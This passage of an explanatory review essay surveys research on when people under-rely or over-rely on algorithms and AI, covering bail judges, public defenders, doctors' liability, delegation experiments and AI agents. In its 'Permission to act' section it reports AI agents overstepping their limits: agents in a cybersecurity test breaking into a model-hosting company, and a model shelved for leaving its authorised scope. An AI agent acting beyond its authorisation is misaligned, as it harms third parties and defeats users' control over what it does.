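Other goals, such as keeping a parent at home with a child, are a less likely explanation for the judges' decisions, because their results were similar across different types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Such goals also would not legally justify the decisions, since the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

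The objection is stronger at sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several goals. A judge who ignores a prediction because it isn't relevant to what she is trying to decide is not under-relying on it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges systematically departed from sentencing recommendations in ways that suggested other objectives. Introducing the risk scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In Pennsylvania, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges overwhelmingly ignored a tool for predicting reoffending, for reasons that went beyond personal distrust.

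### Public defenders

A professional can also reject a tool without looking at its recommendations. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders, who represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software too little for the researchers to measure its effect on sentences.

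In a test, the software predicted sentences more accurately than the lawyers did. In interviews, lawyers doubted it would help them and were reluctant to change how they worked. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had. Others had ethical concerns about its design.

Doubts about the software's benefit may have been reasonable. A better prediction helps a client only if it changes something, such as the lawyer's advice on whether to accept a plea bargain. If it rarely does, the software may not be worth even a few minutes per case to a lawyer with a heavy caseload. Accuracy alone does not establish that the software is worth the time, and the experiment could not test this because the lawyers hardly used it.

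The complaint about missing information is weaker. If the software's typical error is half the lawyer's, she should still give its prediction most of the weight. She should look at the software's figure first, then adjust it for what she knows about the client.

Public defenders have different worries about language models. Stammbach and Henderson (2026) interviewed 17 defenders for *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* and report that one common barrier to using AI is the risk of hallucination, when a model presents false statements as true. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), defenders considered courtroom work and defence strategy the least suitable tasks for AI because these depend on trust and on judging the context. They also wanted a person to check anything an AI produced. These are reasons to limit what an AI does, but they have little bearing on a tool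 that only predicts a defendant's sentence.

### Who gets the blame

Professionals also have their own positions to protect. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Needless detention is therefore the safer mistake for a judge and the harder one to learn from, and the same missing outcomes make overrides hard to study.

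Fear of blame can make professionals rely on a tool more as well as less, because they can put some of the blame on its recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The paper's abstract suggests that the recommendations gave judges "reputational cover" if a released defendant was arrested for violence.

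Greater reliance does not always mean better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. They soon went back to their usual practice, and misconduct rates changed little. Doctors may feel a similar pressure. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* proposes a model in which a recommendation becomes the default and departing from it has a downside of its own, for instance because a doctor fears the consequences.

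Liability can also discourage doctors from using a better tool. In malpractice cases, courts generally judge a doctor by whether she gave the care that a competent colleague would have given. An AI might recommend an unusual treatment that works better on average. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient is harmed, she has to defend a departure from normal practice, whereas if the usual treatment had caused the harm, she could say that most doctors would have done the same.

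A short calculation shows how large this difference must be to make refusal pay. Let p again be the doctor's accuracy and q the tool's, and suppose that an error made by following the tool costs her k times as much as an error made without it. Following the tool is safer for her when

k < (1 − p) / (1 − q).

If a doctor is right 80% of the time and a tool is right 90% of the time, she makes twice as many errors without it. Refusing the tool therefore protects her only if she is blamed more than twice as much for an error made with it as for one made on her own. If she is blamed three times as much, she protects herself by refusing, and her patients suffer twice as many errors. If she were right only 60% of the time, she would have to be blamed more than four times as much for refusing to protect her. Blame can easily explain why a doctor refuses a slightly better tool, but it has to be very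 lopsided to explain why she refuses a much better one.

Mock jurors do not seem to treat doctors as unevenly as this argument assumes. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting it and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

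More recent evidence suggests that ignoring an AI can be legally risky. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist worried about such a jury might follow up everything the AI flags, which would protect her but could put many healthy patients through unnecessary tests.

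Both studies asked people about imaginary cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Doctors also act on what they expect a jury to do. If they wrongly believe that standard care will always protect them, they may reject a better tool and still not be protected.

Using AI can also damage a person's reputation even when nothing goes wrong. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll report four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and others did rate AI users as less competent and less motivated. The penalty also affected how people assessed job candidates. A more accurate tool leads to fewer lawsuits but does not remove this penalty, which depends on being seen to use the tool at all. The penalty may lead some people to hide their use of AI rather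 than give it up.

Overriding an accurate tool can suit a professional but be bad for the people who depend on her, as when a doctor refuses a better tool to avoid blame. A manager who hires someone he likes over a candidate with a better test score may be satisfied with the result, but the firm will have to pay to train a replacement sooner. Telling the doctor or the manager how accurate the tool is would change little. The hospital or the firm would have to change the consequences they face for following it.

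Self-protection explains less in the cases where researchers measured overrides most carefully. The radiologists misused the AI's predictions even when no patient could sue them, and most judges would have had fewer of the visible failures they get blamed for if they had followed the algorithm while releasing people at the same rate. Self-protection explains even less in laboratory tasks like the one in which participants did not delegate 42.3% of decisions to a 90%-accurate AI, because a wrong answer there does not harm a patient or anyone's career.

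## Delegating to language models and AI agents

A court can measure how well a bail algorithm does its one job. But a student may use a chatbot both to correct her grammar and to plan her holiday, and it may be excellent at one and poor at the other, so she needs separate evidence about each task.

That evidence soon goes out of date. Someone who is right about 80% of the statements in the fact-checking experiment would have become less accurate by copying GPT-4o, but would become more accurate by copying GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later. If she last tested an AI in 2024 and still habitually overrules it, she is probably making a mistake, even though the habit was sensible when she formed it.

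Some language models can also work as AI agents, carrying out steps such as sending an email or buying a ticket. An agent can do harm that a wrong answer on a screen cannot. Its user has to judge both how often it is right and whether it will stay within the limits she sets.

### Learning from each answer

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how people learn about one AI that does several jobs. The 240 American participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned day trips, and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 decisions in all. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

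In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, so they learned about the AI even when they had not used it. After every round, they estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right.

To judge these estimates, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held her first opinion. Before each task, they asked what she would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what she would believe if it turned out to be wrong. From her replies they worked out n, the number of past answers that her opinion was worth. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, her estimate should change after the t-th answer by

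(outcome − previous estimate) / (n + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a user initially estimates that an AI is right 50% of the time, and gives that estimate as much weight as four observed answers. One right answer should raise her estimate to 60%, and nine right answers out of ten should raise it to 79%. Participants moved only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the way), which would leave her at about 65% after those ten answers. If she is right 70% of the time herself, she will go on deciding alone, although she should already expect the AI to be more accurate. Slow learning would also lead her to overrate a bad system. After three right answers out of ten, her estimate should fall to 36%, but it would still be about 43%.

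The benchmark came from participants' own replies, so falling short of it means they moved less than they had said they would. Part of the gap may be noise, because careless replies to hypothetical questions make a measured response look weaker than it is. The estimate also averages over right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether wrong answers have a larger effect than right ones.

Like the operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant, participants delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate and less when they were more confident in themselves. In a model that included both factors, a ten-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and a ten-point increase in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. The two effects are close in size and the difference could be due to chance, although Biswas and colleagues call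 belief in the AI the dominant influence.

Slow updating might partly explain why people in a 2026 experiment declined to delegate 42.3% of decisions to an AI they knew was 90% accurate. Someone who first expects the AI to be right 50% of the time, and moves only halfway towards the disclosed 90%, would act as if it were right 70% of the time and keep any decision they felt fairly sure about. This is a conjecture, because the evidence for slow updating comes from participants who learned from answers and were not told the AI's accuracy. Researchers could test it by asking people, after disclosing the accuracy, how often they expect the AI to be right.

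### Carrying an impression from one task to another

Participants did the three tasks in random order, and their opinion of the AI carried over from one to the next. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about three points higher in the next. This could partly be because some people think well of AI whatever they see. But when the researchers left stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. General attitudes cannot explain that result, because the task order was random.

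Biswas and colleagues take a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The AI was the same throughout, and someone who knows nothing else about its travel planning can reasonably learn a little from its grammar. How much depends on how closely the system's abilities are correlated. People's abilities are correlated in familiar ways. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Vafa and others in which participants could predict a person's performance on one task well from his performance on another, but predicted a language model's poorly.

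People's choices in an older experiment are harder to defend as sensible inference. In Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, 611 people predicted how much water two fictional crops would need and could delegate either prediction to an AI. A rule of thumb made them fairly accurate on one crop, but the other was much harder. Systematic AI errors on the hard crop made people delegate the easy one less, even when the AI's predictions for the easy crop were the best possible. Systematic errors on the easy crop could have the opposite effect, making people delegate the hard one more when the AI's predictions for it were the best possible.

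If participants had been estimating the AI's general ability, errors on either crop should have lowered their opinion of its ability on the other. Perhaps they thought an AI that failed at the easy job and excelled at the hard one was a specialist. Because the effects were opposite, a developer cannot assume that fixing a fault in one function will make people use the others more.

The first case is probably the most common. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case has good reason to distrust its citations but has learned very little about whether it can proofread. If she also stops using it to proofread, she may be under-relying on it.

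People also begin with different expectations. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief that was about eight points higher. When people learn slowly, such differences will persist even after they have seen a good deal of evidence.

### Experts and AI agents in a quiz

Most experiments measure either delegation or advice-taking, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both in the same people. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the players knew nothing about the agents at first.

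On "tossup" questions, any player could interrupt the reading to answer. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and shut all its members out of the question. The agents could interrupt too, unless their team had muted them, and muting lasted for the rest of the match. Leaving an agent unmuted was therefore a form of delegation, since it could answer before its teammates knew what it would say. In one match, an agent heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent.

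Muting helped eight of the nine teams score more on tossups than they would have with their agents always active. Teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every agent would perform. Compared with that ideal, 73% of the 387 muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early. The early decisions came about ten questions too soon on average.

Gor and colleagues count late muting as over-reliance. By the definition used here, it is over-reliance only if the team already had enough evidence to mute the agent, and comparing the team's choices with perfect foresight cannot show whether it did. Teams could not unmute an agent during a match, so waiting for a few more answers was often reasonable. The agents were also active unless somebody muted them, whereas participants in most delegation experiments have to choose the AI each time. This difference may help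 explain why teams erred towards delegating too much.

On "bonus" questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Muted agents still gave advice on these questions, so a team that distrusted an agent's timing could use the agent's knowledge. Over 1,440 such decisions, teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the advice and 81.7% afterwards. An agent picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

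Errors of reliance were rare. The published version gives rates of 3.7% for under-reliance and 1.5% for over-reliance, slightly below the 3.9% and 1.7% in the May 2026 preprint. The preprint describes the 3.9% both as a share of the chances to be helped and as a share of the times the team's first answer was wrong. The second description fits its other figures better. In 38.4% of all decisions, the team was wrong at first and at least one agent was right. Teams adopted a correct answer from an agent 94.4% of the time. If this rate refers to those decisions, teams missed 5.6% of their chances to be helped, which is about 3.8% of the times their first answer was wrong.

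The players missed one good suggestion in eighteen, which is a small failure compared with keeping 42.3% of decisions from a reliable AI. But in about half of cases they had no first answer or were not confident in it, and in those cases they accepted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. They could also read the answer before accepting it. The result is encouraging about experts who take advice, but it is weaker evidence about people who must delegate a decision before seeing the answer.

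Teams did worse when an agent repeated their mistake. If one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer while the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 60.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The percentage probably comes from no more than about 50 decisions, since on the reading above teams missed only about 31 correct suggestions in total.

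Keeping an answer that one agent shares may not be a bias. An agent's agreement is a good reason to keep an answer, because two sources seldom arrive at the same wrong answer to an open question by chance. If a team and one agent, agreeing against the other agent, are right 80% of the time, keeping the shared answer is the best policy, even though the team will be wrong in one case out of five. Counting only the cases in which the shared answer was wrong makes this policy look mistaken. To identify a bias, the researchers would have to report how often the shared answer was right.

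The agents' confidence scores helped little, because a score of 90% from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. When humans and agents disagreed, choosing by confidence did barely better than chance. Teams still got better at judging the agents' answers. When the two agents gave different answers, the share of the time that teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Players saw the correct answer after each question and played for only a couple of hours, which suggests that people can quickly learn when to trust a particular system if they get such clear feedback, though few chatbot users do.

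### Predicting what an AI would choose

Many decisions that people might delegate have no right answer, such as how much risk to take with their savings or how much to give to charity. For these, a user needs to know whether the AI would choose as she would. In January 2025, He and colleagues tested how well people can predict an AI's choices. They asked 300 Americans to make nine choices involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o had chosen, on average, when told to decide for a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of the actual average.

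| Choice | People's average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both earn less if both defect | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

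In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For the bet, people were also wrong about the direction in which the AI's choices would differ from their own. Individuals projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that it would give about 3.5 more. Another 300 people, who predicted the choices of other humans, projected their own tastes about as strongly but were more accurate. The researchers found no sign that frequent AI users predicted GPT-4o's choices better.

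He and colleagues show with a model that these mistakes lead to too much delegation. Suppose a woman's ideal donation differs from the AI's by 20 tokens because her tastes are unusual. She projects away 40% of the difference, so she expects a gap of 12. If her loss grows with the square of the gap, as it does in the model, she expects a loss of 144, but the real loss is 400. She will then delegate to avoid the effort of deciding, even when the effort would be worthwhile.

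The same mistake could have the opposite effect, discouraging delegation, when the AI reasons better than people do. In the guessing game, the target was two thirds of the average guess, or about 34, so GPT-4o's guess of 24 was closer than the typical human guess of 51. Someone who expects the AI to guess as they do would see no benefit in using it. Participants in this experiment did not delegate anything, so both effects remain predictions. GPT-4o's choices are a poor guide to a current model's, but people may expect any model to choose as they would if they cannot see its choices.

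People can also misjudge an agent built around their own preferences. In Ellis and Huang (2026), *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 Americans chose between lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's past choices and another copy that person's instructions. The copy given past choices matched 74% of the person's later choices, the copy given instructions matched 71%, and a copy given no information about the person matched 65%.

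Participants also picked which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that matched their choices better, which is not significantly more than chance. Participants mostly acted on their beliefs, with 82% picking the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but many of those beliefs were wrong. Because both options were AIs, picking the worse agent was not under-reliance.

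The mistake usually made little difference, because the agents differed by only three points on average. With 13 choices to match, a single choice is worth nearly eight points, so the better agent must often have won by luck. Still, a person who always picked the agent that had seen her past choices would have been right in about 62% of the cases that were not ties. Instructions that Claude wrote from a person's choices also worked better than the ones she wrote herself (73% against 71%), so a user who finds an agent disappointing may be seeing the limits of her own instructions rather than of the system.

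### Permission to act

Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent does as she asked and buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. If it had recommended the flight instead of buying it, she would have noticed the layover and lost nothing.

An agent with a high success rate may also do something that its user never authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a report that August by the evaluation organisation METR. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These were tests by a developer, so they do not show how often ordinary users would face such breaches, but they do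 show that a very capable system can overstep its limits. Greater capability may also make a breach worse, because a better agent can find more ways around a restriction.

The rule for when delegation pays needs another term for this risk. Let h be the chance that the agent does unauthorised damage on one task, and H the cost of that damage. With p and q for the accuracy of the person and the system, G and L for the gain and loss at stake, and c for the cost of use, delegating pays when

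(q − p)(G + L) > c + hH.

In the earlier example, a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time, so if a decision wins or loses a dollar, delegating it gains her 60 cents on average. Now suppose the system is an agent that needs access to her bank account and could lose $6,000 of her money. Delegating is then worthwhile only if the agent causes that loss in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks.

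She cannot learn this from experience. After N tasks without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A hundred good results are enough to show that the agent is more accurate than she is, but the accident rate could still be 3%. She would need about 30,000 tasks without an accident to be confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

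Reducing H is much easier. If she gives the agent a payment card with a $50 limit, delegating is worthwhile as long as accidents happen on fewer than 1.2% of tasks, and 250 tasks without an accident would be enough to support that. She can also approve each payment herself after the agent prepares it. This takes some of her time and protects her only if she reads what she approves.

### When holding back is a mistake

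Refusing an agent access to a bank account can therefore be prudent even for someone who knows that its answers are better than her own. H is much smaller when she is only deciding whether to look at its answers. A manager may be right not to let an agent send emails to customers, but she needs a different reason for refusing to read its drafts, which she could check in a minute and discard.

In a 2026 survey by King's College London, 42% of respondents said they limited their use of AI, most often because of privacy and next most often out of habit. Privacy is a good reason to withhold medical records from a chatbot, but a person who also avoids asking it questions that contain nothing private may be under-relying on it. Habit is a weaker reason, because it may have begun with a sensible judgement about an older model or never have been based on evidence.

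Someone who refuses to delegate because of outdated evidence is not necessarily making a mistake, but new evidence is often easy to get. Suppose she makes 1,000 similar decisions a year, a right answer is worth $2 more than a wrong one, and there is a one-in-three chance that the latest model is ten percentage points more accurate than she is. A test that would reveal this is worth up to 1/3 × 0.10 × $2 × 1,000, or about $67 a year. She could run the model on 50 old cases whose answers she knows, without letting it take any action. If the test would take an hour and she instead keeps relying on what she saw in 2024, her caution is hard to distinguish from disuse.

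## What makes people delegate more, and whether they delegate better

Someone who tests a new model on old cases before relying on it learns whether she should give it more of her work. Employers and developers can get people to rely on a system in other ways, some of which would work just as well for a bad system. A measure may increase how often people follow all of a system's outputs, right or wrong, or only how often they follow the right ones.

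In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person and an AI always disagree, so exactly one of them is right each time. At first the person follows the AI in half of the cases where it is right and a quarter of those where it is wrong. One intervention raises both rates by 20 percentage points, and another raises only the first.

| | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Correct, if the AI is right in 40 cases | Correct, if the AI is right in 80 cases |
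|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 50% | 25% | 65 | 55 |
| More reliance everywhere | 70% | 45% | 61 | 67 |
| More reliance only where the AI is right | 70% | 25% | 73 | 71 |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 100% | 40 | 80 |

More reliance everywhere lowers her score from 65 to 61 with the weaker AI and raises it from 55 to 67 with the stronger one. If a is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, raising both rates by d changes the share of correct answers by d(2a − 1). The share rises when the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements, which in yes-or-no cases happens whenever it is more accurate than the person overall. So a person who is right 60% of the time will usually gain from delegating more to an AI that is right 90% of the time, even if she gets no better at choosing which cases to delegate. If the AI is about as accurate as she is, she gains only by choosing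 those cases better.

### Measures that raise use

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combines 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23. Changes to the context worked better than those concerning the person or the algorithm, with an effect of 0.55. The paper names two promising ideas for future research: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task as more objective.

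The delegation rate in the 2026 experiment with a 90%-accurate AI was 57.7%. If willingness to delegate is normally distributed and these effects are in standard deviations, an effect of 0.23 would raise that rate to about 66%. The most successful group of measures, with an effect of 0.55, would raise it to about 77%, and people would still keep nearly a quarter of their decisions.

These effects are reductions in aversion, which do not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate. Both of the promising ideas could also lead people to use a bad algorithm. Describing a task as objective does not improve the algorithm, and the number of satisfied users is good evidence only if those users could tell whether its answers were right.

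*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports that people used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning. In its five experiments, 1,167 people could use algorithms or their advice in financial or medical tasks, with money at stake. Participants in the 2015 work on algorithm aversion believed that algorithms repeat their mistakes while people learn from theirs. The label addresses that belief, and corrects it if the algorithm really does improve. But the label gives someone no reason to delegate if she accepts that an AI is right 90% of the time and thinks that she is right 95% of the time.

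Letting people adjust a model's forecasts raised both use and accuracy, but mainly because the model was better than they were.

### Explaining the output

An explanation shows the user which facts led to an output. It could help her decide whether to rely on the output, because she might notice that the AI has overlooked a relevant fact, such as a broken leg.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 200 people in March 2025. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They received no feedback. The original model was right 98% of the time, but the researchers tampered with its input data so that it was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's answer.

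On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice lowered their average score by about 0.4 correct answers.

People who found the AI's reasoning clearer made more switches of both kinds. The study's statistical model splits the link between clarity and harmful switches into two opposing parts. Among people who trusted the AI's competence equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches (−0.26 on a standardised scale). But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches (+0.43 combined). The overall association was +0.17.

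However, only the explanations were randomly assigned. Participants rated the AI after finishing the tasks, so some may have called it competent because they had already followed it. Comparing people who saw explanations with those who didn't avoids this problem. The published correlations imply that people with explanations made, on average, about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones, and either difference could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that explanations do harm, but it doesn't support the idea that they help people recognise the right outputs.

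Explanations should help most when people doubt how a system works. A patient who fears that a program ignores her rare condition may accept its advice if an explanation shows that it considered the condition. If she declines because she overrates her own judgement, the explanation doesn't correct that. When the system is poor, making it seem clearer may add to over-reliance, as the explanations for the soldier detector did when they raised trust in detectors that did not deserve it.

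### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence score for each case helps show which cases an AI is likely to get wrong, which an overall accuracy of 90% does not. Suppose an AI reports accurate confidence scores of 80% on one case and 55% on another. A person who would be right 65% of the time on either case should delegate the first and keep the second. But if she believes she is right 85% of the time, she will keep both, and the scores will not help her.

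*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed results from earlier experiments that showed people an AI's confidence. People often rely on the AI more when its displayed confidence is high, but their final accuracy does not always improve. Ma and colleagues think researchers have neglected people's confidence in themselves, which people compare with the AI's.

The fact-checking experiment fits this account, because participants who saw an accurate probability for each statement still gave their own evidence too much weight. The scores also have to mean the same thing across systems, which they did not in the quiz tournaments.

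### Showing people their own errors

If people keep decisions because they overrate themselves, an obvious remedy is to show them how often they are wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people on multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI got four of the first six questions right, and after those six, participants estimated how many they had got right themselves.

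The 101 people who overestimated their own scores had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of their disagreements with it, compared with 53% for people who guessed their scores correctly. The overestimators got 45% of the questions right, but would have got 67% right by copying the AI. But part of the link between overestimating and rejecting the AI's advice follows from how the researchers measured overestimation. Someone who rejects correct advice gets a lower score, so any given guess about her score is more likely to be too high.

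Half of the participants then answered four questions with feedback, which gave the right answer and explained why a wrong choice was wrong. The other half answered the same questions without feedback. Among the 87 people who received feedback and had misjudged their first score, the average error in guessing their score fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. People who had overestimated themselves went from 46% correct to 51%, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

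These changes may have little to do with the feedback. A person who has bad luck on the first six questions is more likely to have overestimated her score, and she will tend to do better on the next six even without feedback. Someone who has been lucky will tend to do worse. Comparing everyone who received the feedback with everyone who did not avoids this problem. When He and colleagues made this comparison, no difference in reliance or accuracy met their threshold for statistical significance. Highlighting the passages behind the AI's answer made no significant difference either.

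The feedback showed people their own mistakes, and also that the AI had answered two of the four practice questions wrong. Losing confidence in the AI may have cancelled out any gain from being more modest about their own ability.

Ma and colleagues tested self-assessment training more closely. They first compared three methods without any AI: asking people to consider the opposite answer, asking them to treat answers as bets, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. Considering the opposite and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found considering the opposite more demanding, so the next experiment used feedback. In that experiment, 117 people predicted other people's incomes with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence on each case.

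The 57 people who received the training rejected fewer correct suggestions than the others, accepted about as many wrong ones, and had higher final accuracy. These results are consistent with the selective improvement in the third row of the table, but the training also made people better at the task. They were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, so their own answers more often matched the AI's correct ones, and the researchers' measure counts a match as reliance.

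Disagreements between people and the AI are a better test. In these cases, trained people were more likely than untrained people to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. But they were not significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer or to be right in the end. They had little to gain from switching more, since the AI was no more accurate than they were. A test with a 90%-accurate AI would reveal much more about under-delegation.

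This training could do little for people who keep decisions because they like deciding. They would learn how much worse they do by deciding themselves, and some would still keep doing it. Other people don't accept the lesson. The Fort Sill students, for example, bet on themselves despite the error counts.

### Letting the AI delegate

People can know their overall error rate without knowing which of their answers are wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), found that this matters a great deal when people choose what to delegate. Participants and an AI classified the same kind of items, and the AI was more accurate. The two together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which items to pass to people, but not when people chose which items to pass to the AI.

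In an earlier version of the paper, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) attributed poor delegation to a lack of "metaknowledge", meaning that people could not assess their own abilities correctly. They distinguished this from reluctance to use AI because people are unaware that they lack metaknowledge. Someone can be willing to delegate and still hand over the wrong items.

Whether delegation improves accuracy can depend on who chooses which cases to hand over. Suppose an AI gets 75 of 100 cases right and a person gets 60. On the 20 cases where the AI is least confident, it gets only 8 right. If it passes those 20 to the person and she gets 12 right, the total rises to 79. The AI only has to identify the cases where it is weak, and the person helps as long as she gets more than 8 of them right. If she chooses instead and keeps 20 cases at random, she gets 12 right where the AI would have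 got 15, and the total falls to 72. She improves the total only if she keeps cases on which she is right more often than the AI.

Measures against aversion could bring the total closer to 75 by making her keep fewer cases, but to get beyond 75 she would have to choose better which cases to keep. Letting the AI assign the cases both reduces the number she keeps and improves the selection. Similarly, the best policy in the fact-checking experiment left people only the statements on which the AI was unsure. But people who value deciding lose the choice of what to decide, and they may resist this arrangement more than they resist advice.

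### When people and AI work together

In most workplaces, people see an AI's output and then make the decision themselves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

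There were exceptions. Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI, but reduced it when the AI was better. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision-making tasks, but significantly better results in content-creation tasks.

Newer AI has not changed the average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update covering many more experiments, puts the combination's advantage over people alone at 0.53 and its shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone at 0.35. The uncertainty range for the shortfall (0.18 to 0.52) includes the earlier estimate of 0.23, so the shortfall has not clearly grown. If scores are normally distributed, a shortfall of 0.35 means that the better of the two alone would beat the combination about 60% of the time.

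The advantage of combining people with AI over people alone is estimated from 1,955 effects, but only 171 of these can also be compared with the AI alone. A typical experiment can therefore show that an AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI is also slightly biased against the combination, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the results, and when the two are close, the pick depends partly on luck.

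When a person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two would alone, the cause can be under-reliance or over-reliance. If the AI is better, the person must have overruled it too often or on the wrong cases. If the person is better, they must have followed the AI when they should not have. The average shortfall combines these two failures, which call for opposite remedies.

Feedback may help people delegate both more and better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most gave participants little opportunity to learn. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone when participants received both explanations and feedback on results, but tended to fall short of it when they received explanations without feedback. This may be because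 people need to see results before they can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. But the studies also differed in many other ways, so the reanalysis recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

### Over-reliance and lost skill

One objection to raising reliance is that people will stop checking the AI's answers. In the car-price experiment, people who took advice from an AI no more accurate than a coin toss gave up more right answers than wrong ones. An employer who spends a year persuading staff to trust a system may also find it hard to make them doubt it when its accuracy falls.

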